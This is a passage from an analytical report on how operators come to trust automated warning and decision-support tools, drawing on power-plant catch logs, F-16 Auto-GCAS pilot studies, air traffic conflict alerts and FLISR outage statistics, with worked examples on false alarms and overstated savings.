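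Luminant values the air preheater catch at $1,530,748 and the booster fan catch at $1,291,738, using what it calls "proprietary calculations". Lost revenue makes up 95 percent of the booster fan figure. Such figures are given to the dollar but depend on guesses about how long the outage would have lasted and the price of electricity. At $40 per megawatt-hour, an 800-megawatt unit loses about $1.5 million in revenue if it is off for two days, and half that if it is off for one. A unit that is off also burns no fuel, so the company loses less profit than revenue.

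Duke Energy has one of the larger documented programmes. Five analysts monitor over 87 percent of its generating fleet, using more than 11,000 models of how the equipment normally behaves, according to *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story* by AVEVA, which sells the software. *Duke Energy's Journey of Digital Transformation* (Heck, 2018) puts the savings up to then at more than $130 million. AVEVA attributes more than $34 million, about a quarter of that total, to a single catch in 2016. If the predicted failure had only an even chance of happening but was logged as certain, that entry alone would make the total $17 million too high.

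These totals measure money, not trust, and the people who use the software may care more about other things. In *Utilities Cashing In On Smart Technologies*, McMahon quotes a utility speaker who said that recognition grew when the technology changed how maintenance specialists worked.

### Fighter pilots and the automatic pull-up

The fullest field record of trust in a system that catches errors comes from the US Air Force, whose F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, since September 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns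 control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval, so it is not a decision-support system, but trust still matters because pilots can switch it off.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite these warnings. Unnecessary warnings led some pilots to turn the systems off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond. The developers of Auto-GCAS therefore ranked avoiding collisions third among their design principles, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

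To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up manually when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers concluded from these flights that the system should not act more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

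For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it rarely took over when it was not needed. Its reliability, which the pilots had experienced in testing, came second. They also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a pull-up approaches, and the manoeuvre, which is the one pilots learn in training.

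These test pilots formed their views before the system had saved anyone in service. They had seen it work in flights designed to trigger it. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the final test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. Such tests establish two premises that a success story leaves open: that the aircraft is heading for the ground, and that everyone on board would notice if the system did nothing.

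In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the same group how their trust had changed. Eleven pilots marked their initial and final trust on a chart against the system's capability. Most started by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the line where trust and capability match. But the pilots also estimated the capability themselves, so the chart shows that their trust came close to matching their own opinion of the system, which may differ from how well it works. Koltai and colleagues also warn that people who helped to develop a system may be biased in its favour.

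Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken soon after the system entered service. The answers supported a model that relates pilots' use of the system to how useful and easy to use they find it. Only about 12 percent had experienced an activation, so most had formed their opinion from training, colleagues and news. A single survey cannot show whether their trust rose when they heard that the system had saved a pilot.

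For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational pilots during the first year. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, partly because it had performed reliably and saved lives. Pilots also kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. Blaming hardware may be accurate, but it also protects the system's reputation, because pilots credit Auto-GCAS with the saves without holding it responsible for the failures, even though a failed sensor leaves a pilot heading for the ground just as unprotected as failed software does.

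### Stories of saved pilots

In February 2015, news reports credited Auto-GCAS with its first save, over Syria. Lachance (2015) writes in the Air Force article *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that researchers working to improve trust hoped for more such coverage. More coverage helps only if pilots trust the system less than its reliability warrants.

The best-known save came in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive while his instructor shouted at him to recover. Auto-GCAS pulled the aircraft up, and the Air Force later released the cockpit video. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes NASA project manager Mark Skoog as saying there had been "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" just weeks after the system's introduction.

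Skoog worked on the system and was giving his impression, not a measurement. But if he is right about the timing, opinion changed before the first save made the news and more than a year before the famous video. Stories of saved pilots may have strengthened trust that already had other causes, such as the small number of unnecessary pull-ups.

Pilots' stories are often about people who died before the automatic ground collision avoidance system (AGCAS) existed. For *In the Seat With AGCAS* (2016), Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, interviewed current and former colleagues and found nobody who disliked the system. One of them believed that four friends would be alive if the Air Force had introduced it five years earlier. He also mentioned only three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. Pilots like him did not need convincing that ground collisions kill people, because they had known the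 victims.

Stories can also mislead. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Other pilots thought they had flown with it but had used a different system.

*Auto GCAS*, published by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had earlier predicted, based on past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The count may be higher because the prediction was too cautious, because some of the 13 pilots would have recovered without help, or because some pilots now take more risks. One test pilot told Koltai and colleagues that he had been more comfortable flying lower with the system.

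### What carries over to a control room

A ground-collision save is about as clear as a catch can be, but even that may take some investigation. The student's instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, told Shapiro that he could not tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled the aircraft up. The cockpit recording showed that the system had. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder. He could conceivably have saved himself, but the system acts so late that he would have had only a second or two to begin an equally hard pull-up.

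Earlier warnings are more useful, but it is harder to prove that they prevented anything. A warning about a bearing, for example, comes days before the expected failure. That gives staff time to order parts, but in those days the problem could also go away or someone else could notice it. When a tool catches a problem at the last moment, there is good evidence that the catch mattered, because there is little time for either to happen.

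On the grid, it is often unclear whether a failure would have happened at all. Contingency analysis warns operators that a line would overload if another one failed, and they change the output of some generators as a precaution. Suppose the other line has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in the next few hours. If operators act on 1,000 such warnings, they prevent about one overload. All 1,000 actions may still be sensible, but it would be wrong to log them as 1,000 prevented outages.

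A control room could copy the Air Force's use of recordings by saving the state of the grid at each warning. Engineers could then rerun the simulation without the operator's action. This would show whether losing the line would have caused an overload, but not whether the line would have failed.

The way Auto-GCAS's developers worked with pilots carries over to grid tools better than the system's saves do. They asked pilots how late the system should act and gave it a manoeuvre that pilots already used. The designers of a grid tool could ask operators which warnings they want to see. They could also make the tool's advice follow the order in which operators usually take measures, which would have answered one of the complaints about ACAT.

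Auto-GCAS also has an easier task than most control-room tools. It responds to one danger in one way, so every activation is evidence about the next. A program that recommends switching actions may give different advice each time, so one good recommendation is weaker evidence about the others.

### Why one vivid catch persuades too much

An operator can calculate how much a catch should change their trust in a tool. Suppose the operator thinks the tool is equally likely to be good, catching 90 percent of real problems, or mediocre, catching 60 percent. The operator should then expect it to catch 75 percent. If it catches the next real problem, the chance that it is good rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the expected catch rate rises to 78 percent. If it misses, the chance that it is good falls to 20 percent, and the expected catch rate to 66 percent. It would then take four catches in a row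 to bring the expected rate back to at least 75 percent.

The calculation is the same whether the catch saved a life or a $40 filter. People do not usually reason this way, because they judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and a video of a diving fighter is easy to recall. None of the Auto-GCAS studies measured how much a single save changed pilots' trust, so the size of that effect is unknown.

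A published success story should count for even less than a catch an operator witnesses. If a fleet had 100 real problems a year, and a good tool caught 90 of them while a mediocre one caught 60, both would produce plenty of dramatic stories, so hearing one hardly helps to tell the tools apart. People also hear the same story several times. Shapiro, AOPA, Jaros and Lockheed Martin, for example, all describe the same rescue in May 2016.

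### What a fair catch log would contain

The history of Auto-GCAS offers a good example of replacing stories with rates. The Air Force had halted the programme after an analysis of accident data. Peter Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis in 2003 and told Shapiro that it "did not have denominators and was not usable". He checked the accident reports and added the number of hours flown. The new figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, and helped get the system approved.

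A catch log for a control room or power plant also needs denominators: every warning, including those that came to nothing, and the number of hours and machines the tool monitored. Someone should also go through the outage and repair records, which exist independently of the tool, and note whether the tool had warned of each failure. Otherwise, the log will contain only the misses that somebody happened to remember.

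Each entry should give the time of the warning, what the inspection found, and when an ordinary alarm or a routine check would probably have revealed the problem. It should also record the software version and the operating conditions, so readers can tell whether the catch is relevant to a later version or to a winter storm. Staff should write down how likely they think the failure is before they open the machine, because almost any failure looks inevitable once they have seen a damaged part. Any price should come with its assumptions and a low and a high estimate. Neither the vendor nor the head of the monitoring centre should decide what counts as a catch, because both benefit from a high total.

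The hardest number to obtain is the share of warnings that would have ended in failure if ignored, because staff normally act on the serious ones. A company can estimate it by running the software on data from before the purchase, when nobody could respond to the warnings. It can also leave some minor faults alone, such as a slightly warm bearing on a cheap pump with a tested spare, and record how many get worse.

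## False alarms, missed events and the loss of trust

A full log of a decision-support system's performance will include false alarms and missed events as well as correct detections. With a given detector, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The balance they choose affects how operators respond to warnings and how closely they watch the system when there are none.

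### Where to set the threshold

American air traffic controllers use a tool called conflict alert that warns them when two aircraft are about to come too close. The software projects both flight paths a short time ahead and computes the distance between the aircraft at each step. If any distance is below a set minimum, it raises the alert. A larger minimum would catch more real conflicts, but it would also raise more alerts for aircraft that would have passed safely.

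Engineers analyse the trade-off between false alarms and missed events with signal detection theory. A detector scores how dangerous each situation looks and warns when the score passes a threshold. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, engineers must reduce the overlap, for example by adding sensors or giving the software an aircraft's planned turns.

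The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the tool should warn whenever the chance of a real problem is above

F / (F + M)

which has the same form as the rule for following advice. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, even a situation with a one in 1,000 chance of being real deserves a warning. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain that designers set a low threshold for this reason. But the calculation is too favourable to warnings if it counts only the seconds an operator loses on each false one. If false alarms also make operators slower to respond to real ones, F is much larger than it looks.

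The further ahead conflict alert projects, the more time controllers have to act, but the more often it warns about aircraft that were going to turn anyway. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn in 12 seconds. The software has no information about the turn, so it raises an unnecessary alert. FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of shorter projections. An earlier field study had suggested that cutting the projection time from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce unnecessary alerts without compromising safety. The researchers did not tell the controllers which setting they were working with, so that expectations would not affect their reactions.

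### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose a tool checks the grid every five minutes for a certain kind of fault. Over 10,000 intervals, or about five weeks, there are 10 real events. The tool detects 90 percent of them and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other intervals. It will produce

10 × 0.90 = 9 true warnings

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false warnings

so only 9 of about 109 warnings, or 8 percent, are real. The operator sees about three warnings a day and a real one roughly every four days.

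Harmless intervals outnumber real events by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. Detecting all 10 events instead of nine would raise the share of warnings that are real to only 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 47 percent.

The table below shows what happens if designers change only a detector's threshold. It assumes that scores for real events and harmless intervals follow two bell curves of equal width.

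| Threshold | Real events caught | Real events missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 999 | 1% |
| As in the example | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Higher | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |
| Very high | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 76% |

An operator who wants most warnings to be real would have to let the tool miss about four of the 10 events. Whether that is acceptable depends on who else might notice the missed events.

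Overall accuracy does not show how many of a tool's warnings are false. The tool in the example is right in 99 percent of intervals, but 92 percent of its warnings are false, and a tool that never warned anyone would be right in 99.9 percent of intervals. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from laboratory research that people do better without an aid whose reliability is below 70 percent. The rule is of limited use in control rooms, because a tool can easily exceed 70 percent and still give mostly false alarms.

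Designers can sometimes increase the share of warnings that are real by warning of something more common. Conflict alert warns of lost separation, which happens far more often than a collision. If the grid tool's definition of an event covered 100 intervals instead of 10, with the same error rates, 48 percent of its warnings would be real. But the extra events would have to be worth knowing about, or warnings about them would only distract operators.

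Some real systems do much worse than the example. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts from a system that manages high-altitude traffic in West Africa. Experts reviewed the 315 alerts and judged 313 of them false.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways operators depend on a warning tool. Compliance is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. Reliance in this sense is narrower than acting on a tool's output in general, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name.

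In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. In the grid example, an operator has good reason to check each warning before acting, because 92 percent are false. But only one of about 9,900 silent intervals contains a real event, so the operator can safely attend to something else while the tool is silent, provided that it is still running.

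Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and the other three each had an automated aid that announced failures by voice. One aid was always right, one announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and one gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60 percent of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

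Misses did not reduce compliance. When the aid that often missed failures did announce one, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds). They agreed with only 35 percent of the false alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before answering.

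False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence, which the theory does not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. But they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid even before any alarm sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*), and found that frequent false alarms also drew their attention to the raw readings and away from other tasks.

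Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lead people to conclude that the aid is bad in general, because people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never. They also point out that the voice interrupted students in the false-alarm group more often, which alone could have hurt their tracking.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. This holds for their experiment, but it is a poor guide to setting thresholds on the grid, where a single miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Only about eight people used each aid, and 56 percent of the warnings from the aid with false alarms were real, compared with 8 percent in the grid example. Later results also conflict. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide to air traffic control alarms written for the FAA, lists studies in which misses reduced compliance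 too, and cites a 2017 experiment in which false alarms were not uniformly worse than misses.

### Do controllers ignore real alerts?

Many designers worry that operators who hear too many false alarms will stop responding to real ones. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and it does occur in the laboratory. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less and performed better on the flying task. In the joystick experiment, however, false alarms made performance on the other task worse. The results probably differ because ignoring an alarm frees attention for the other task, while checking it takes attention away.

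Controllers at work seem to behave differently. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. The facilities with the most false alerts did not have more late or missing responses, as would be expected if false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. Nor did they have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

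Those early responses may explain why there was no cry-wolf effect. Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can spot a conflict without relying on the alert. FAA procedures also require them to evaluate every conflict alert without delay. About half of these alerts were true, so a controller who ignored them would soon have dismissed a true one.

The finding is still weaker than it first appears. If each facility counts as one data point, only a correlation above about 0.88 would pass the usual significance test, so a moderate cry-wolf effect could easily go undetected. Facilities also differ in traffic and staff experience, which could mask an effect. The sample contained only about 260 true alerts. If false alarms caused controllers to ignore one extra true alert in every 1,000, a sample this small would probably not include a single case, but over many years the effect could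 lead to a collision.

Allendoerfer and colleagues had studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings two years earlier. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the conflict alerts in en-route airspace and 44 percent of those nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, such as aircraft passing too close, which suggests that the lack of response was not a cry-wolf effect. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that the software followed its rules correctly but gave controllers no useful information.

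This figure is compatible with the 47 percent that Wickens and colleagues found, because an alert can be true and still be a nuisance if the controller is already solving the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers, though they based this warning more on research in other fields than on their own data. The two studies should not count as fully independent evidence, because Wickens commented on Allendoerfer and colleagues' analysis and both studies used data from five en-route facilities, so they may share some records.

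Accident reports are more worrying. The FAA commissioned the 2007 study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or responded to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, had identified the same problem in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006. These cases show that controllers sometimes fail to respond to real alerts, but false alarms may not have been the cause, since a controller may not have seen or heard the alert.

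The laboratory and field results are consistent if the cry-wolf effect depends on whether operators have other ways to find out about a problem. The effect should be strongest when operators cannot easily see the danger for themselves and have another urgent task. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that it is especially problematic under high workload, when people have no time to judge whether a signal is reliable. A grid operator facing 1,000 alarms an hour is in a worse position than an air traffic controller who can see both aircraft on a screen. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at five air traffic facilities therefore does little to show that grid operators would also be unaffected during alarm floods.

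### Reducing false alarms without hiding real problems

Staff sometimes respond to excessive alarms by muffling, disabling or ignoring them, which means they can miss real warnings too. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an American air traffic facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has more recently discussed how information overload can lead controllers to ignore or disable alerts.

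The FAA has a more careful way to reduce unnecessary alerts. It can suppress conflict alerts in a defined area where they are usually unnecessary, but staff formally review 20 percent of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered one. If a review shows that an alert would have been appropriate, they remove the suppression. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, this policy could also inform ways of improving trust in automation. It would also suit a grid tool, because it produces a count of the misses that a quieter setting causes.

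Other measures keep the warning but make it less disruptive to controllers. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a snooze function that would bring a suppressed alert back if the situation met further criteria. They also recommend graded alerts that become more conspicuous as danger approaches. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest showing the chance that a predicted loss of separation will happen. In the grid example, an operator could then distinguish a warning with a 2 percent chance of being real from one with a 60 percent chance, even though the tool's warnings are right 8 percent of the time overall. The displayed probabilities would have to be accurate, or operators would have reason to distrust them too.

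### How trust falls and recovers

Several of the best-known experiments on changes in trust used a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that the effects of a fault on trust were spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous.

A simple model illustrates what this means. Suppose that

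new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × score for the latest trial

where a normal trial scores 80 and a faulty one scores 20. An operator who starts at 80 falls to 62 after a single fault, then climbs to 67, 71 and 74 over the next three normal trials. Five faults in a row would reduce trust to about 30. The numbers are invented, and Lee's statistical model was more complex, but the pattern shows why a questionnaire given just after a fault may exaggerate the lasting damage.

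How far trust falls depends on more than the harm an error does. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that in a similar plant any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants also watched the automation more closely when they trusted it less, which is useful when there is a fault but takes time from other work.

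Researchers disagree about how far distrust spreads. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe later experiments in which errors in one signal quickly reduced trust in seven others that were perfectly reliable. Participants may have seen the signals as parts of one system and the components as separate machines. If so, a company that puts its alarm sorter, forecasts and switching advice in a single AI assistant risks losing operators' trust in all three when one goes wrong, though none of these experiments tested such an assistant.

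Trust can recover after a fault. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation experiment, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Participants regained lost trust when they then used the machine without errors, and the type of fault had relatively little effect. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also repeated the experiment with undergraduates, but failed to reproduce the claim that trust starts with faith. The machine's apparent dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

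Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people using an aid that diagnosed faults, and found that its failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. This can be rational, because people who already expect a tool to be right learn more from an error than from a correct answer. In the earlier calculation of how a catch should change an operator's expectations, it took four catches to make up for one miss.

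Trust probably recovers much more slowly in a control room than in a laboratory, where participants can complete many trials in an afternoon. The grid tool in the example catches a real event about once every four days, so four catches would take about two weeks. A tool for severe winter storms might take years to catch that many. None of these experiments followed licensed operators using a machine-learning tool for that long, so it is unknown how many would still be paying attention when the tool was next correct.

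### Why mistakes on easy cases cost more

An error on a case that operators find easy is likely to reduce their trust more than an error on a hard case, partly because it is stronger evidence that the tool is poor. Suppose a good tool gets 1 percent of easy cases and 20 percent of hard cases wrong, while a poor tool gets 10 percent and 40 percent wrong. An operator initially thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good or poor. A mistake on a hard case lowers the chance that the tool is good from 50 to 33 percent, while a mistake on an easy case lowers it to 9 percent.

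Operators can also be more certain that a tool has made a mistake when the case is easy. When a tool recommends an unusual way to relieve several overloaded lines, they may never find out whether another plan would have worked better. When it recommends cutting off customers and the operator can see a cheaper solution, as happened with ACAT, the mistake is obvious. The operator also gains nothing from help with a problem they could have solved alone, so even a rare error seems unacceptable.

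But cases that are easy for people are not always easy for software. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe how aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly fly towards each other before they turn. A controller knows that the published routes keep them apart, but conflict alert projects their current courses and warns of a collision. The false alarm can look like a foolish mistake about a routine manoeuvre, but it is poor evidence of how the tool would perform if one aircraft strayed from its route, because the planned turn would then no longer keep the aircraft apart.

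A controller who understands this can ignore the alert on those approaches and still take it seriously elsewhere, much as British controllers learn to filter out spurious conflicts. Without that understanding, a controller may reasonably conclude that the whole tool is bad. That conclusion is harder to avoid with a neural network, because even its developers may not know why it got an easy case wrong or which other cases share the fault.

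## Reduced outages as evidence

Utilities often judge an automated tool by whether customers get better service, without examining each of its decisions. For example, they publish how many outages they believe FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) has avoided. This software reroutes power around a damaged section of line in the distribution network, which carries electricity from substations to homes and businesses. Utilities have used versions of it since the 1990s, according to the trade magazine T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026).

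### How FLISR restores power

Suppose a tree falls on a power line divided into three sections by switches. A breaker at the substation opens, and everyone on the line loses power. FLISR then reads the sensors along the line. A sensor between the substation and the tree has registered a surge of current, but the next sensor, beyond the tree, has not. The damage must therefore lie between them.

The software opens the switches on both sides of the damaged section. It then closes the substation breaker to supply the healthy section before the damage, and closes a normally open tie switch so that a neighbouring line can supply the healthy section beyond the damage. Customers on the damaged section must wait for a repair crew, but the crew knows roughly where to look.

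The neighbouring line needs enough spare capacity. If it can carry 8 megawatts and already carries 6, it can take on a section that draws 1.5 megawatts but not one that draws 3. FLISR can carry out these steps by itself, usually in less than a minute. It is a decision-support system only when an operator must approve the steps first, which can take five minutes or more.

### Counting customers and minutes

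Utilities measure the size of an outage with two numbers. Customers interrupted is the number of customers who lose power for at least a set minimum time, usually five minutes in the United States. Customer-minutes of interruption is the total number of minutes those customers are without power. If 100 customers lose power for 30 minutes, the outage totals 3,000 customer-minutes.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) uses both measures. It covers 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014 at five utilities that had received federal grants. The figures are more than a decade old but are still useful because they separate automatic switching from switching that an operator approved.

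| | Operator approval | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer-minutes, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer-minutes, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching does much better on customers interrupted but only slightly better on customer-minutes. The five-minute rule can produce this difference even if both versions choose the same switches. Suppose a fault takes 90 minutes to repair and cuts off 1,000 customers, 600 of them on healthy sections. Without FLISR, the utility counts 1,000 customers interrupted and 90,000 customer-minutes.

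If FLISR restores power to the 600 customers in one minute, their interruption is too short to count. The utility counts 400 customers and 36,000 customer-minutes, a reduction of 60 percent in both. If an operator takes a few minutes to approve the plan and the 600 get their power back after six minutes, the five-minute delay makes little difference to most customers, but all 1,000 now count as interrupted. The number of customers interrupted then does not fall, while customer-minutes still fall by 56 percent, to 39,600.

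Automatic switching's better result on customers interrupted is therefore weak evidence that it makes better decisions. The comparison is also largely one between companies. CenterPoint Energy, in Houston, required operator approval, while Duke Energy, Southern Company and Pepco Holdings used automatic switching, and NSTAR, in Massachusetts, moved through its three operating modes to full automation during the project. The outages differed too, since the study estimates that the average customer would have been without power for 65 minutes in the outages that operators handled and 89 minutes in the others.

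### Totals that do not add up

According to the study's summary, about 270,000 fewer customers were interrupted and customers lost 38 million fewer minutes of service. The reductions in the detailed tables add up to only 208,489 customers and 18.1 million minutes. The summary's figure for minutes is impossible for the outages in those tables, because they would have caused only an estimated 35.8 million customer-minutes of interruption without FLISR.

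The summary may include outages that are missing from the tables, but the study does not explain the difference. Two tables also have their column headings for customers and minutes swapped. The summary's average reductions, 45 percent for customers and 51 percent for minutes, do match the tables. The U.S. Department of Energy's web page about the study gives only these percentages, which are safer to quote than the totals.

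### What would have happened without the tool

Each percentage compares a real outage with an estimate of the same outage without FLISR, which nobody can observe. The study does not describe how the utilities made this estimate. It depends heavily on the assumed speed of manual restoration, because crews and operators could often have restored the healthy sections before the repair was finished. The table below applies three assumptions to the same 90-minute fault, with FLISR restoring 600 customers in one minute.

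| Without FLISR, the 600 customers would have waited for | Customer-minutes without FLISR | Reduction credited to FLISR |
|---|---|---|
| The repair, at 90 minutes | 90,000 | 60% |
| A crew to move the switches by hand, at 40 minutes | 60,000 | 40% |
| An operator to move the switches remotely, at 10 minutes | 42,000 | 14% |

The last row is the fairest test of the software alone. A utility that installs FLISR usually also installs remote-controlled switches, sensors and radio links, and a good operator could achieve much of the improvement by hand with that equipment. The 60 percent in the first row therefore greatly overstates the value of the program that chooses which switches to move, though it may be a fair estimate of what the whole project achieved.

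An uncertain estimate of avoided outages can be good enough for an investment decision. T&D World reports that Pacific Gas & Electric, in California, spent $194 million on FLISR and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outage, worth $828.8 million. At the same value per minute, the project would break even if the true saving were 23 percent of the estimate. But an operator deciding whether to approve a switching plan needs to know how often such plans are wrong, which can't be worked out from the company's total.

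A utility can reduce outages overall even if some automated operations make them worse. Suppose FLISR handles ten faults like the one above. It works correctly on nine, but on the tenth it overloads the neighbouring line, so the original 1,000 customers stay without power and another 2,000 lose it. In total, 6,600 customers are interrupted instead of 10,000. The utility can truthfully report a 34 percent reduction, although one operation in ten made an outage three times as large.

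Counting only operations also leaves out the times when FLISR should have acted but did not. Such failures do occur. NSTAR found places where its radio network did not reach the new switches, and the Department of Energy lists battery failures among the most common maintenance problems. If FLISR should have acted in 400 outages of similar size but acted in only 266, an average reduction of 45 percent in those 266 becomes 30 percent across all 400.

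### Bad lines, good years and other repairs

Utilities tend to install FLISR first where service is worst. Pepco Holdings targeted its worst-performing lines, and Duke Energy considered each line's outage history. A line with four faults a year offers eight times as many chances to help customers as a line with one fault every two years, so these early projects probably reduced outages more per line than extending FLISR to the rest of a utility's network would.

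Choosing bad lines for upgrades also makes comparisons between years misleading. Suppose 1,000 identical lines have outages at random, averaging one per line each year. In any given year, about 80 of them will have three or more outages, with an average of 3.3. The following year, those 80 lines will average one outage again, a fall of 70 percent, even if nobody has upgraded them. Real lines are not identical, so the effect is smaller in practice, but some improvement would follow any upgrade to the worst lines, even an ineffective one. The 2014 percentages avoid this problem because they compare estimates for the same outage.

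Credit for a reduction in outages is hard to divide when a utility makes other upgrades at the same time. Suppose a utility expects 10 faults that each interrupt 1,000 customers. Tree trimming alone would halve the number of faults and prevent 5,000 customer interruptions, while FLISR alone would prevent 6,000. Together they would prevent 8,000, leaving 2,000. If each department claims what its own project would have achieved alone, the claims add up to 11,000.

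Some common measures can get worse when FLISR works well. EPRI's *Distribution Grid Resiliency* (2015) gives the example of four outages that each affect 1,200 customers and last one, two, one and four hours. FLISR restores half the customers almost immediately in all but the longest outage. Customers lose 7,200 hours of service instead of 9,600, but the average length of a counted interruption rises from 2.0 to 2.4 hours because many of the shorter interruptions no longer count. In the 2014 study, the average also rose with automatic switching, from 89 to 93 minutes. T&D World's claim that FLISR lowers this average is therefore not always true.

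Storms can have a similar effect. Pennsylvania and New Jersey, for example, let utilities leave a storm out of their reported figures if it interrupts service to 10 percent or more of their customers. For a utility with a million customers, a storm that interrupted service to 110,000 would not count. If FLISR reduced that to 90,000, the storm would count, and the utility's record would look worse. EPRI found that at least two utilities had this happen.

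### Florida's figures for 2025

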